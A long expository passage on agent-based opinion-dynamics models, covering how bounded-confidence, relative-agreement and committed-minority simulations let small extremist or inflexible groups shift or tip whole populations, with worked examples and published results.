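In the last case, the two open-minded agents hear the lone agent at 0.20 and move slightly towards it. They remain close enough to the eight closed-minded agents to pull them along, and this repeats every round. The lone agent hears nobody until the two open-minded agents come within 0.10 of it, so it stays where it is for 56 rounds. The mixed group therefore ends up further from the centre than a group in which everyone is open-minded. The lone agent is closed-minded and apart from the rest, but not especially extreme.

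Lorenz (2008), in *Heterogeneous bounds of confidence*, studied such mixtures in larger populations and first found that they help agreement. Under the pairwise rule, 1,000 agents with a threshold of 0.11 formed four big clusters, and 1,000 with a threshold of 0.22 formed two. A half-and-half mixture agreed near the centre, apart from small groups at the ends. A uniform population needs a threshold of about 0.27 to reach the same result. The closed-minded agents maintained a small central cluster that two big side clusters would have absorbed if everyone had been open-minded. The open-minded agents then slowly pulled the side clusters towards it.

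The same interplay can pull everyone to one end. Lorenz repeated the half-and-half run with the same starting opinions but different random meetings. Two big clusters formed, and both drifted towards 0 because each was in contact with a very small closed-minded group just below it. Another run, with different thresholds, ended in a consensus close to 1.

The most striking run used the Hegselmann-Krause rule with 50 agents, five of them open-minded. The whole population came to agree on a very extreme opinion, at the opposite end from where the five had started. Lorenz then kept all the starting opinions and changed only which five agents were open-minded. This time two closed-minded clusters formed, and the five stayed between them, listening to both but unable to bring them together. The same starting opinions can therefore lead to extreme agreement or lasting division, depending on which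 few agents are open-minded.

These simulations have no built-in bias to the left or right. As with equal thresholds, opinions cannot drift overall under the Hegselmann-Krause rule if each kind of agent starts out spread perfectly symmetrically. Lorenz's calculations with a continuous density of agents show that this balance is fragile. Rounding errors were enough to upset it, so Lorenz had to restore the symmetry after every step, and the drifts reappeared when the starting density was slightly uneven. A random sample of opinions is always somewhat uneven, so drift can occur without any special cause, in a direction determined by chance.

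Rounding is also a problem in these models when thresholds are equal. Hegselmann warned in 2023 that finding every threshold value at which the outcome changes requires exact fractions instead of the usual floating-point arithmetic.

### Larger populations and the return of disagreement

Lorenz's run had 50 agents, so it doesn't show whether a large population would also drift to one end of the opinion range. Schawe and Hernández (2020), in *When open mindedness hinders consensus*, simulated up to 131,072 agents, all able to hear one another, and gave each a threshold drawn at random from a range. They kept the bottom of the range at 0.05 and raised the top in steps, which made more of the agents open-minded.

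Consensus appeared when the top of the range reached about 0.22, held at 0.30, and was gone at 0.40. Very open-minded agents take account of opinions across so much of the scale that they move almost straight to the centre. Closed-minded agents can move only a short distance per round, and by the time they have started to move, the open-minded agents are out of their reach. When the open-minded agents are somewhat less open, they move more slowly and bring the closed-minded agents with them.

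The loss of consensus at 0.40 is mild. In the run that Schawe and Hernández describe in detail, about 90% of the agents ended close to 0.44, in three clusters so near each other that a coarser measure would have counted them as one. The clusters stayed apart because their members could hear different small groups, left behind near 0.32 and 0.68. A vote would have been as lopsided as under full consensus. So "non-monotonic" results, in which consensus appears and disappears as openness rises, may describe the number of clusters but be of little use for predicting elections.

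Molignini (2025), in *Nonmonotonic consensus transitions in bounded-confidence dynamics on unbiased networks*, found a similar reversal when all agents shared one threshold and the number of contacts varied. Molignini simulated random networks of 50 to 500 agents, with 1,000 networks for each setting. Agents heard only those they were linked to. With thresholds near 0.2 and few links, adding links first helped agents agree and then divided them again. A network of 200 agents with about twelve contacts each could produce a majority cluster, holding at least 60% of the population, at a threshold of only 0.13. Molignini interprets the reversal as a sign that extra links can strengthen local groups that share an opinion.

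Very sparse networks never reached unanimity, even at high thresholds, because a few agents always remained isolated, but more than 90% of agents did end up in one cluster. The effects of sparse contact shrank as the population grew, and for large, well-connected networks the threshold for consensus settled near the familiar 0.2. Molignini classified outcomes by the number and size of clusters, not their positions, so the results show whether agents agree but not which side they end up on.

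### U-turns on networks

In *On the side-effects of compromising*, Perrier, Schawe and Hernández (2023) gave agents different thresholds and placed them on a network. Their largest populations had 92,681 agents, linked at random with an average of ten contacts each. Agents drew their thresholds from a range starting at 0.05. When the top of the range was 0.35, populations built in the same way ended in three different states.

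In the "mild" state, most agents spread over a band around the centre without quite agreeing. Closed-minded agents remain at both ends, and because open-minded agents in the band are influenced by some from each end, neither end draws the band to itself. In the "skewed" state, one end draws the central group to itself, while the closed-minded agents at the other end lose contact with the group and stay where they are.

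The third state is the U-turn. The majority first moves towards one end, as in a skewed run, but a few open-minded agents lag slightly behind it and happen to be linked to a closed-minded agent at the opposite end. These few act as a bridge because they hear both the majority and the closed-minded agents, who hear almost nobody else. Over many rounds they draw the majority back across the scale, until nearly the whole population agrees on the opposite extreme. This is the eleven-agent example on a large scale, with the network determining who can hear the closed-minded minority. In one skewed run, Perrier and colleagues found two agents who could have formed a bridge, since their opinions were close enough for the open-minded one to listen, but they had no link and the majority stayed where it was.

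A U-turn takes roughly a hundred times as long as the other two outcomes, and one of the runs Perrier and colleagues illustrate was still mid-turn after 20,000 rounds. They point out that an election campaign may end before a population settles. A vote held while the majority was still near the right-hand end would elect the right, even though the population would later agree on the far left. The result then depends on the timing of the vote as well as on the thresholds, and nobody has established how many rounds of the model correspond to a week of real conversation.

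Schawe and Hernández did not see extreme consensus in the fully mixed populations of the 2020 study, where everyone can hear everyone, but Lorenz did see it in a fully mixed group of 50. Population size probably explains much of the difference. In a large mixed population, each agent averages over thousands of others, so chance irregularities cancel out. On a network where each agent has ten contacts, irregularities persist however large the population is, because each agent depends on only a handful of others. The thresholds also differed. Lorenz used two fixed types, with 90% of agents closed-minded, while Schawe and Hernández drew thresholds evenly from a range.

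The three states separated clearly only in large networks. The pattern looked quite different at 1,024 agents, a size typical of published work. On a square grid, where agents hear only those nearby, a few runs never settled because a small group of neighbours kept repeating the same opinion changes, much like the six-agent cycle of Etesami and Touri.

The U-turns show that a majority can cross the entire scale without extremists planted by the modeller, a bias to one side or news from outside. The runs cannot show how often this happens in real electorates. Perrier and colleagues estimated the probability of each state from 1,000 runs, but the probabilities depended strongly on the range of thresholds. They saw no way to set that range from real data, so they explored all of it. The runs also start with opinions spread evenly across the scale, which puts a tenth of the population in the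 outermost tenth at each end, far more than in an electorate where most people are near the centre. Even within the model, the final state of a run is hard to predict. A first attempt with a small neural network gave no conclusive results, which Perrier and colleagues attribute partly to the small number of runs.

### Tolerance that shrinks as opinions become extreme

In all the mixed populations so far, each agent's threshold stays constant. But people with extreme views often feel strongly about them, and strong feelings can make people less tolerant of disagreement. If they do, an agent's threshold should shrink as its opinion becomes more extreme.

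Suppose 0 now stands for indifference and 1 for an extreme view, and the threshold falls linearly from 0.4 at 0 to zero at 1. Two agents at 0.30 and 0.55 meet under the pairwise rule. Their thresholds are 0.28 and 0.18, and the gap between them is 0.25, so only the more moderate agent moves, to 0.425. At their next meeting the gap is within both thresholds, and they compromise at about 0.49. With a fixed threshold of 0.28, both would have moved to 0.425 at the first meeting. Each such encounter pulls the compromise a little towards the extreme.

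In simulations with 20,000 agents, the population breaks into separate clusters as usual if the most moderate agents have a small tolerance threshold. If their threshold is above roughly 0.35 to 0.45, depending on how quickly tolerance falls off, most of the moderates gather in a single cluster that moves up the opinion scale until everyone holds the extreme view. Greater tolerance among the moderates thus makes the final population more extreme, even when very few agents hold extreme views at the start.

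Deffuant, Keijzer and Banisch (2025), in *How opinions get more extreme in an age of information abundance*, showed that shrinking tolerance can make even a lone agent more extreme. The agent's attitude a lies between −1 and 1 and starts at 0. It reads items of information drawn uniformly from the whole scale, moves a little towards any item whose distance from a is within the threshold 0.4·exp(−3a²), and ignores the rest. The threshold is 0.40 for a neutral agent, 0.19 at an attitude of 0.5 and 0.02 at either extreme.

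They compared an agent that had 10 items to choose from with one that had 100, over 150 readings and 10,000 repetitions. With 10 items, attitudes spread out but moderate ones stayed common. With 100, attitudes beyond 0.5 on either side became considerably more frequent, although the items were balanced on average. A small stock of items leaves gaps on the scale, and an agent drifting outward usually reaches a gap and finds nothing more extreme within its threshold. A large stock has few gaps, so the agent can keep moving outward. As it does, its threshold shrinks, and it no longer accepts the moderate items that could have brought it back. When the threshold stayed constant, the effect disappeared.

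Individual agents in this model can move to either extreme, so abundant balanced information would produce extremists on both sides without helping either side win. Deffuant and colleagues say that only the minority who read a great deal about an issue would be affected, and they call the process speculative until experiments confirm it. In their second model, the agent accepts or rejects arguments for and against a proposal, and it also develops extreme attitudes when arguments are plentiful. Making extreme items rarer keeps attitudes mostly moderate in the first model but only delays the move to the extremes in the second.

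## Simulations of a few extremists among moderates

In the worked example of 2% against 8%, the moderates started in agreement and their thresholds never changed. But in the simulations in this section, moderates start out spread over the whole scale, and in several models a conversation changes an agent's threshold as well as its opinion. A moderate who has listened to one extremist may then stop listening to the others.

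Most of these models use a scale from −1 to 1. This is twice as long as the 0 to 1 scale in the earlier sections, so a threshold of 1.0 here is equivalent to 0.5 there.

### The relative-agreement rule

Deffuant, Amblard and colleagues (2002), in *How can extremism prevail?*, asked how an initially marginal opinion can become the norm in a large population. They gave each agent an opinion x and an uncertainty u. The uncertainty works like a confidence threshold, so each agent covers the segment of the opinion scale from x − u to x + u.

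Agents meet in random pairs. When agent i influences agent j, the calculation has three steps.

1. Find the overlap h of the two segments. It is the smaller of their two upper ends minus the larger of their two lower ends.
2. Compute the relative agreement, r = h/u_i − 1. This is the part of i's segment that overlaps with j's, minus the part that doesn't, divided by the segment's length.
3. If r is above zero, x_j becomes x_j + μ·r·(x_i − x_j) and u_j becomes u_j + μ·r·(u_i − u_j). Otherwise j ignores i.

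Swapping i and j in these steps gives j's influence on i. As in the ordinary pairwise model, μ sets the size of each adjustment.

If both agents have the same uncertainty u and their opinions are a distance d apart, r equals 1 − d/u. Influence so fades gradually with distance and reaches zero at d = u, where the ordinary model cuts it off abruptly. Unequal uncertainties make influence asymmetric. The overlap can't be longer than j's own segment, so j ignores anyone whose uncertainty is at least twice its own.

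Suppose a moderate at 0.2 with an uncertainty of 1.2 meets an extremist at 0.9 with an uncertainty of 0.1, and μ is 0.5. The extremist's segment, from 0.8 to 1.0, lies inside the moderate's, which runs from −1.0 to 1.4, so the relative agreement is 1, its highest value. The moderate moves to 0.55 and its uncertainty falls to 0.65. The extremist does not move, because the overlap of 0.2 is smaller than the moderate's uncertainty. A second moderate at −0.5, equally far from the first and also with an uncertainty of 1.2, would have had a relative agreement of only 0.42 and would have left the first one's uncertainty unchanged.

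After this single meeting, the moderate's segment also runs from −0.10 to 1.20, so an extremist on the other side, at −0.9, can no longer influence it.

### Three outcomes from the same number of extremists

Deffuant and colleagues drew opinions at random from the whole scale and then gave the most extreme agents at each end an uncertainty of 0.1. All other agents shared a larger uncertainty. Three runs with 200 agents and the same number of extremists at each end show the range of results.

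| Share of extremists | Moderates' uncertainty | What the moderates did | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4 | 96% stayed away from the extremes | 0.03 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 43% joined the positive extreme, 56% the negative | 0.49 |
| 10% | 1.4 | 98% joined the negative extreme | 0.97 |

The indicator y summarizes a run. If p₊ and p₋ are the shares of moderates who end at the positive and negative extremes, then y = p₊² + p₋². It is 0 when all moderates stay moderate, 0.5 when they split evenly between the extremes, and 1 when they all go to the same extreme.

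For questions about elections, y is a poor measure because it does not record which extreme won and can give different outcomes the same score. A run in which 70% of moderates join one extreme and 30% stay in the centre scores 0.49, the same as the second run in the table. An average of 0.5 over many runs could come from a mixture of runs that end in unanimous centrism and runs that end in unanimous extremism.

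Such a mixture occurred when Deffuant and colleagues repeated the third run with the same settings but new random opinions. Only one moderate joined an extreme, and the others agreed near the centre.

### Why the moderates' uncertainty matters most

Deffuant and colleagues ran 84,000 simulations with 1,000 agents each to find out which setting had the most effect. They varied the share of extremists from 2.5% to 30%, the uncertainty of both groups, the imbalance between the two extremes and the step size μ. The extremists' own uncertainty made no significant difference. Weisbuch (2018), in *From anti-conformism to extremism*, summarises the results by the moderates' uncertainty. At 0.4 or below, the extremists win over a few per cent of the moderates. Around 1, the moderates split between the extremes, and from 1.4 upwards most of them end at a single extreme.

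The moderates' uncertainty matters so much because it determines which of them the extremists can influence. An extremist at 0.9 can influence a moderate only if the distance between them is smaller than the moderate's uncertainty. With an uncertainty of 0.4, it can influence moderates above 0.5, a quarter of the scale, and with 1.4, those above −0.5, three quarters of the scale. Extra extremists at 0.9 meet these moderates more often, but they can't influence any others.

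At intermediate uncertainties, the more central agents drive the move to the extremes, while those nearest the extremes at first move inward. When the moderates' uncertainty is 0.8, an agent at 0.7 has a segment from −0.1 to 1.5. There are no agents beyond 1, so most of the agents it listens to are closer to the centre, and it moves inward. An agent at 0.3 listens to everyone above −0.5, which includes all the extremists on the right and none on the left. These extremists count at full weight despite the distance, whereas a moderate at 0.9 would count at only a quarter of that, so the extremists pull the agent a long way.

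With wide uncertainty and few extremists, the process has two phases. At first nearly everyone listens to nearly everyone, so the moderates gather near the centre and the extremists have little effect. But meetings with extremists lower the moderates' uncertainty, and the moderates pass this on to one another. By the end of the first phase, the central cluster is usually a little off-centre by chance, and the extremists on the far side can no longer influence its members. The extremists on the near side then pull the cluster towards them. Each time a member meets one of them, its opinion jumps outward, then falls back towards the cluster, moving the other members' opinions slightly outward.

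In the repeated run that ended in the centre, the cluster happened to form very close to 0. Its members' uncertainties then became too small to reach either group of extremists.

When uncertainty is wide, a larger share of extremists makes a one-sided outcome less likely. In a run with 20% extremists and an uncertainty of 1.6, a cluster began to form at the centre, but the extremists split it into two nearly equal parts. When there are few extremists, the cluster has time to form and then moves to one side as a block.

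When one group of extremists was larger than the other, a wider range of settings led the population to a single extreme. With equal groups, chance determined the direction. A calculation that replaced the agents with a perfectly even density of opinions produced only symmetric outcomes, but a slightly uneven starting density was enough to send the population to one side. Lorenz found the same fragile balance in populations without extremists.

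In all of these simulations, anyone could meet anyone else. *The role of network topology on extremism propagation*, by Amblard and Deffuant, instead puts the relative-agreement model on small-world networks, where most contacts are local and a few link distant parts of the population. According to Zheng and Porter, the population drifted to one extreme only on a particular family of these networks.

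### A replication that disagreed

The computer scientists Michael Meadows and Dave Cliff looked through more than 150 papers that cited the 2002 study and found no independent check of its results. In 2012 they published their own, based on two separately written programs.

Their programs agreed with each other but not with the original. All three outcomes appeared, but average y rose smoothly with both the moderates' uncertainty and the share of extremists, peaking at only about 0.5. Where extremists were few and moderates very uncertain, y was close to 1 in the original but close to 0 in the new results. Meadows and Cliff (2014), in *The Relative Disagreement Model of Opinion Dynamics*, concluded that the model needs 20–30% extremists. They also argued that a population unstable enough to go to one extreme must also be unstable enough to split or return to the centre, so no setting should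 produce a one-sided result every time.

Deffuant and the three co-authors of the 2002 study replied in 2013 that the new programs had stopped too early. The programs measured y after 40,000 meetings among 200 agents, when the central cluster was often still moving toward an extreme. The four ran Meadows's own program for 240,000 meetings instead, and they counted moderates as converted beyond 0.7 rather than 0.8, because many converts settle slightly short of the extremists. These changes reproduced the original map. With few extremists and very uncertain moderates, often more than 80% of runs ended at one extreme. The 2002 paper had specified neither the run length nor the cut-off for converts.

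In *Bounded confidence model with fixed uncertainties and extremists*, Mathias, Huet and Deffuant (2016) also trace the disagreement to the stopping rule, though Deffuant took part in the dispute. Meadows and Cliff repeated their 2012 map in 2014, after the reply had appeared. The reply is more convincing because it recovers the original result from the critics' own code with two small changes that anyone can repeat.

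The dispute nevertheless exposed a weakness in the model as a description of politics. After 40,000 meetings each agent has had about 400 conversations, and the population still looks moderate. The drift is slower with 1,000 agents, and the reply reports the outcome after four million meetings, or 8,000 conversations per agent. If the drift keeps slowing as the population grows, an electorate of millions might not complete it between two elections.

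### Thresholds that never change

In the relative-agreement model the moderates become less open as they talk, which makes it hard to separate the effect of their openness from that of its decline. Mathias and colleagues kept every uncertainty fixed. They used the ordinary pairwise rule with 400 agents and a step size of 0.5. The extremists held opinions of exactly −1 or 1, half at each end, and had one hundredth of the moderates' uncertainty. With 5% extremists, the result depended on the moderates' uncertainty u as follows.

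| u | Outcome |
|---|---|
| well below 0.5 | about 1/u separate clusters |
| around 0.5 | two camps, one at each extreme |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | one central cluster |
| 0.9 to 1.1 | everyone at a single extreme |
| above 1.1 | opinions never settle |

One-sided extremism appears where the moderates' uncertainty is about equal to the distance from the centre to each extreme, as in the 2%-against-8% example. A cluster at 0 with an uncertainty of 1 only just reaches both extremes. A small move towards one puts the other out of reach, so the cluster cannot stay at the centre. In this range of uncertainty the outcome was one-sided every time, which answers the theoretical argument of Meadows and Cliff.

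The fixed thresholds also help to explain why the relative-agreement model produces one-sided extremism over a much wider range of starting uncertainties. Moderates who start with an uncertainty of 1.4 become less uncertain, and their cluster becomes unstable when their uncertainty is close to 1. Deffuant and Weisbuch (2008) analysed this process in *Probability Distribution Dynamics Explaining Agent Model Convergence to Extremism*. Sometimes the uncertainty falls through the critical region before the cluster has drifted far, and the population stays in the centre.

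If the moderates' uncertainty stays above 1.1, their opinions never stop changing. A moderate at 0 that meets an extremist at 1 jumps to 0.5. If it then meets another moderate at 0, it drops to 0.25, and it may soon meet an extremist from the other end. With 10 million agents and an uncertainty of 1.8, Mathias and colleagues found that the overall distribution of opinions nevertheless became stable, with a central peak and smaller ones at 0.25 and 0.5 on either side, where such jumps end. The proportion of time a single agent spent in each part of the scale over a million time steps matched the proportion of a million agents there at one moment. Many different starting distributions led to the same final one.

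In such a population, opinion polls would hardly change from month to month, even though many voters were switching sides. Mathias and colleagues compare these agents to swing voters. With equal numbers of extremists at both ends, neither candidate would have a lasting advantage.

If the two groups of extremists differ in size and the moderates are open to opinions across the entire scale, the ratio of the groups' sizes determines the moderates' mean opinion, as in the hand-worked example with unlimited reach. With 6% extremists on the right and 4% on the left, the mean settles at 0.2.

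### A smooth rule, and empathy that leans one way

Both the fixed and the changing thresholds cut influence off completely at some distance. Deffuant, Amblard and Weisbuch, in *Modelling Group Opinion Shift to Extreme*, replaced the cut-off with a weight that falls smoothly and never quite reaches zero. An agent with opinion x and uncertainty u gives a partner with opinion x′ the weight

g = exp(−((x − x′)/u)²)

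and moves to (x + g·x′)/(1 + g). Its uncertainty changes by the same formula. They ran this model with 100 moderates and five extremists at each end, whose uncertainty was 0.05.

| Moderates' uncertainty | Weight that a moderate at 0 gives an extremist at 1 | Outcome | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | practically 0 | only a small part of the moderates join the extremes | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | the moderates split between both extremes | 0.53 |
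| 1.2 | 0.50 | the negative extremists attract all the moderates | 0.83 |

Here y also depends on how far each cluster is from the centre. It is the sum, over all clusters, of the squared share of moderates in the cluster times the cluster's distance from 0.

The same three outcomes therefore appear without any sharp cut-off. The smooth model also removes the zone of central agreement that separated the two-extremes outcome from the single-extreme one in the relative-agreement map. Deffuant and colleagues could find no plausible psychological reason for that zone.

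Two equal camps can score at most 0.5, so if the moderates formed two camps, the value of 0.53 in the middle row means that the larger held at least about 62% of them. That side would have won an election comfortably, even though the extremists were equally numerous on both sides and the outcome counts as a split.

In small groups, the gap in certainty between extremists and moderates matters. A single extremist with an uncertainty of 0.05 drew ten moderates with an uncertainty of 1.2 all the way to its position. When those uncertainties were 0.4 and 0.6, the group reached consensus near the average of its initial opinions. When they were 0.1 and 0.15, it split into several clusters.

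Deffuant and colleagues wanted to reproduce group polarisation, the shift towards an extreme that can follow a group discussion. The extremist model can do so only if some members are extreme and very sure of themselves, so they also tried a version without designated extremists, in which agents take their partner's point of view into account. An agent computes the position it would move to under the smooth rule and the position its partner would move to. Its new opinion is a weighted average of the two, with weight 1 − μ on the first and μ on the second.

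The lean comes from an asymmetry in this empathy. Agents give a weight of μ to partners with higher opinions but only α·μ to partners with lower ones, where α is below 1. The asymmetry is based on social comparison theory, which holds that people dislike falling behind others in the direction their group values.

In simulations with ten agents and μ = 0.01, the group shifted markedly towards the extreme when every agent's uncertainty was 0.05 and α was 0 or 0.1. The shift was small with larger uncertainties or a weaker lean.

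A single meeting shows why. When an agent with an uncertainty of 0.05 meets an equally certain partner whose opinion is 0.4 higher, neither would move under the ordinary smooth rule, because the weight g is practically zero. Empathy moves the agent up by 1% of the distance, or 0.004. If the partner is 0.4 lower and α is 0, the agent does not move. Over many meetings, the group's opinions rise towards those of its highest members. With an uncertainty of 0.4, ordinary averaging moves the agent about 0.108 towards the partner, whether higher or lower, and empathy adds only 0.002 when the partner is higher. The group agrees near its average long before this upward lean has an effect.

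Planted extremists produce an extreme consensus when moderates are very uncertain, whereas one-sided empathy does so when everyone is sure of their opinion. Empathy caused smaller shifts than a planted extremist did. Unlike the unequal thresholds in the earlier sections, empathy has no limit on the upward side, so a partner at any distance can pull an agent.

### When more radicals convert fewer people

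The models so far place extremists at both ends. Hegselmann used the Hegselmann-Krause rule to test the expectation that, with a single group of radicals, every extra radical helps the cause. Opinions ranged from 0 to 1. The 50 moderates started at evenly spaced opinions, and the number of radicals at 0.9 ranged from 1 to 50. The moderates' threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.50.

For some thresholds, the number of moderates who ended at 0.9 fell steadily as the number of radicals grew. For other thresholds, a few radicals converted no moderates, a somewhat larger group converted all of them, and a still larger group converted fewer.

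For example, with a threshold of 0.25, moderate A starts at 0.70 and moderate B at 0.48. A can hear both B and the radicals at 0.90, but B can hear only A.

| Radicals | A after round 1 | B after round 1 | Final opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.590 | A and B at 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.838 | 0.590 | A and B at 0.90 |
| 9 | 0.844 | 0.590 | A at 0.90, B at 0.59 |

Nine radicals pull A so far in one round that B loses contact with it, but one radical pulls A slowly enough for B to follow until B is within reach of the radical. Radicals can win over distant moderates only through the people in between, and a large group converts those people too fast for the moderates to follow. The election result is the same in all three cases because B starts as a left-wing voter at 0.48 and ends on the right.

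Hegselmann points out that a single charismatic leader whose opinion counts nine times has the same effect in this model as nine radicals. Extra charisma can therefore also reduce the number of converts.

In a second version, the moderates' thresholds shrink as they listen to the radicals, whose thresholds are zero. Converting all the moderates then requires much higher starting thresholds, so declining openness protects them from a single radical group. In the relative-agreement model, with extremists at both ends, declining openness can instead make the moderates more vulnerable, because the central cluster loses one of the two groups that had held it in place.

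These results come from one run for each combination of settings, always with the same regular starting opinions. Hegselmann warns that this regularity may hide effects of the random bunching in real samples. It was also an open question whether the absolute number of radicals matters or only their ratio to the moderates. Hegselmann and Krause developed the model further in 2015.

### Extremists who start as moderates

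As Meadows and Cliff pointed out, a model that includes extremists from the start cannot explain where they come from. In their model, all agents start as moderates, with opinions between −0.8 and 0.8 and random uncertainties. Agents who agree enough move closer, as in the relative-agreement model, while agents who disagree strongly enough move apart with probability λ.

With λ at zero, every population stayed in the centre. At higher values, some runs ended at both extremes or at a single one, though most still ended in the centre. Extremists can therefore emerge from ordinary disagreement, but in this model they take over only if agents have a fairly strong tendency to recoil from opponents.

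In Weisbuch's model, extremists emerge because some agents want to stand out. Most agents are conformists, who follow the ordinary pairwise rule. The others are anti-conformists, who aim for a position beyond the average of the opinions within their reach, by δ times the standard deviation of those opinions. Anti-conformists on the right aim further right, and those on the left aim further left.

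If the opinions within an anti-conformist's reach of 0.3 are spread evenly, their standard deviation is about 0.17. With δ = 2, the anti-conformist then aims for a point 0.35 from their average, just beyond the furthest opinion within its reach. As it moves, new opinions come within reach and it aims further out. In the simulations, anti-conformists reached the edge of the distribution within a few tens of steps.

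A few anti-conformists pulled a large part of the conformists with them, but only if they spoke up more often than everyone else. In Weisbuch's runs with 1,000 agents, 5% were anti-conformists. They account for 5% of a conformist's conversations if they speak as often as others, and 51% if they speak 20 times as often. The minority's share of the conversation therefore matters more than its size. As in the 2002 model, the conformists' uncertainty had the greatest influence, and the more uncertain they were, the more of them the anti-conformists won over.

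### When the moderates hold

Extremists fail to win over the moderates in several of these models, even when moderates start out very open. Deffuant and colleagues compared their rule with three versions of ordinary bounded confidence. One-sided extremism appeared at uncertainties around 1 in the version with fixed thresholds and above about 1.1 in the version where partners average their uncertainties. It never appeared in the third version, and a split between both extremes was very rare.

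In that third version, an agent adjusts its uncertainty to the spread of the opinions it has accepted, regardless of how certain its partners are. As the moderates' opinions converge, the spread shrinks and so does their uncertainty. The extremists' opinions soon fall outside the range the moderates will accept.

The models' predictions about extremism therefore differ largely because they make different assumptions about what makes people less open. If certainty spreads from person to person, extremists make moderates less open while pulling them towards their own views. If people instead become certain because those around them agree, the moderate majority becomes less open first, and the extremists remain isolated. Choosing between these assumptions requires data on how openness changes in real conversations, which simulations cannot provide.

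Glass and Glass (2020), in *Social Influence of Competing Groups and Leaders in Opinion Dynamics*, studied rival groups that never change their opinion under the Hegselmann-Krause rule. In many circumstances, these groups moderated the normal agents instead of polarising them. The group with the best outcome was often neither very large nor very small, and neither very extreme nor very central. But small changes in the settings could lead all the normal agents to join one group instead of the other.

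### Two equal media sources

Moderates who listen to both sides stay balanced only if each side's pull weakens as they move towards it. In the media model of Zheng and Porter the pull strengthens instead, because an agent is more likely to meet the source on its own side. The earlier sections gave the resulting drift for a cluster that already exists. The simulations also show when such a cluster forms, how fast it moves and whether it lasts.

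The 10,000 agents start with random opinions. Two agents who meet both move to the midpoint if their opinions are closer than the confidence threshold. An agent who meets one of the sources, at M or −M, moves halfway towards it, whatever the distance. An agent with opinion x chooses the source at M rather than the one at −M with probability 1/(1 + exp(−5x)), which is 50% at the centre and 73% at x = 0.2.

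With the media sources at 0.5 and −0.5, the critical threshold was about 0.5. Below it the agents formed two camps, and above it they formed one dominant cluster. Three or more large clusters never appeared, although they do in the same model without media when the threshold is small. The two sources pulled the smaller groups towards one side or the other.

Only the dominant cluster drifts, so the agents must first be open enough to one another to reach a consensus. Beyond that, the threshold had no visible effect on the cluster's path or its final position. If x is the position of the cluster and p the share of steps that involve a media source, the cluster moves at the speed

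dx/dt = (p/4)·(M·tanh(2.5x) − x)

where one unit of time allows each agent about one interaction. Doubling the amount of media contact doubles the speed everywhere but leaves the final position unchanged.

More extreme sources have a much stronger effect. With p at 0.1 and sources at ±0.5, a small lead over the centre takes about 111 units of time to double. With sources at ±1, it takes about 18, and the cluster's top speed is nearly 12 times as high. The minimum for drift, M = 0.4, corresponds to sources at 0.3 and 0.7 on the scale from 0 to 1, so sources can break the balance without being near the ends of the scale.

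The drift carries a cluster further to the side it is already on, so it does not change the winner if everyone votes for the nearer of two candidates at −1 and 1. It makes a narrow lead in opinion secure. Chance decides the winner earlier, when the cluster first settles on one side of the centre.

The formula treats the cluster as a single block, and its predictions differ somewhat from the simulations. Zheng and Porter attribute this to their simplifying assumptions and correct for it by reducing M by 0.008. However, some of the difference also arises because their expression for the final position assumes that the speed curve is a symmetric parabola. For M = 1, this expression gives 0.83, whereas solving the drift equation directly gives 0.99. For M = 0.5, the two values are 0.39 and 0.36.

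The consensus may also not last. In a run with a threshold of 0.65 and sources at ±0.65, the dominant cluster stopped drifting after about 3 million steps. A second large cluster appeared on the other side of the centre after about 10 million steps and was still growing when the run ended at 50 million.

Occasional contact with the opposing source is probably the cause. The cluster sits at about 0.58, and around 5% of its members' media contacts are with the source at −0.65. One such contact moves an agent to about −0.03, where the cluster can still influence it and it will usually return. If it meets the same source again before returning, it moves to about −0.34. It is then more than 0.65 away from the cluster, so its former group no longer influences it, and it mostly meets the source on the left. A vote after 5 million steps would have been close to unanimous, but a later one would have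 shown a growing opposition, although neither the sources nor the rule had changed.

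## Committed minorities when there are only two options

On a ballot with two candidates, voters with opinions of 0.48 and 0.02 count the same. Many modellers therefore drop the opinion scale and give each agent one of two options, A or B. They can then read the vote share from the model without adding a vote rule. Starnini and colleagues mention referendums, two-candidate elections and decisions to buy a product as situations that fit this model.

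When there are only two options, all supporters of A disagree with all supporters of B to the same degree, so confidence thresholds have no meaning. Agents cannot compromise, and no group can move out of another's range. An extremist differs from a moderate only by refusing to switch, so the committed agents in this section may hold ordinary views. The earlier result in which 2% beat 8% cannot occur here, because it relied on the larger minority being out of range. The size of a minority can now decide whether it wins.

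### Majority rule in groups of three

*The role of inflexible minorities in the breaking of democratic opinion dynamics* (Galam and Jacobs, 2007) models a public debate as a series of small discussions. In each round, the whole population splits at random into groups of three, and everyone in a group adopts its majority opinion, except that a share a of the population is committed to A and never switches. The total share supporting A, including the committed, is p. There are four kinds of group, depending on how many of the three members support A.

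| Group | Probability | Members supporting A afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| three for A | p³ | all |
| two for A, one for B | 3p²(1 − p) | all |
| one for A, two for B | 3p(1 − p)² | one if the A supporter is committed, otherwise none |
| three for B | (1 − p)³ | none |

In the third row, the lone A supporter is committed with probability a/p and makes up a third of the group. That row therefore contributes 3p(1 − p)² × (a/p) × 1/3, or a(1 − p)². The new share supporting A is

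p′ = 3p² − 2p³ + a(1 − p)²

Subtracting p shows where support stops changing:

p′ − p = (1 − p)·(2p² − (1 + a)p + a)

The right-hand side is zero when everyone supports A and at the solutions of the quadratic in the second bracket. Without committed agents, these solutions are 0 and 0.5, so the initial majority always wins. With 10% of agents committed to A, they are 0.115 and 0.435. If A's support starts below 43.5%, it settles at 11.5%, barely more than the committed agents. If it starts above 43.5%, everyone ends up supporting A.

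As a grows, the two solutions move towards each other. They meet when (1 + a)² = 8a, which gives a = 3 − 2√2, or about 17.2%. Above this tipping threshold, B has no stable position left, and A wins even if all the uncommitted agents start with B.

Support for A is only 29% when the two solutions meet, so an opinion poll taken just below the threshold would show B with a safe lead. If 16% of people are committed to A and everyone else starts with B, support for A levels off at about 23%. With 18% committed, it passes half after 33 rounds, and with 20%, after 15 rounds. Galam and Jacobs point out that 15 rounds may take many months. An election could easily be held before then, and B would win it.

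### Passing through a mixed state

In *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011) use the binary agreement model, in which agents can temporarily hold both options. At each step, a randomly chosen speaker names an option to a randomly chosen listener. A speaker who holds both picks one at random. If the listener doesn't hold the named option, they add it. If they already hold it, both agents keep only that option.

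A supporter of B who hears A then holds both opinions. Hearing A again makes that agent an A supporter, and hearing B makes it a B supporter again. Committed agents speak and listen like everyone else but always support A.

Everyone else starts with B. Write p now for the committed share and z² for the share of the population that supports only B. Any resting point at which B survives must satisfy

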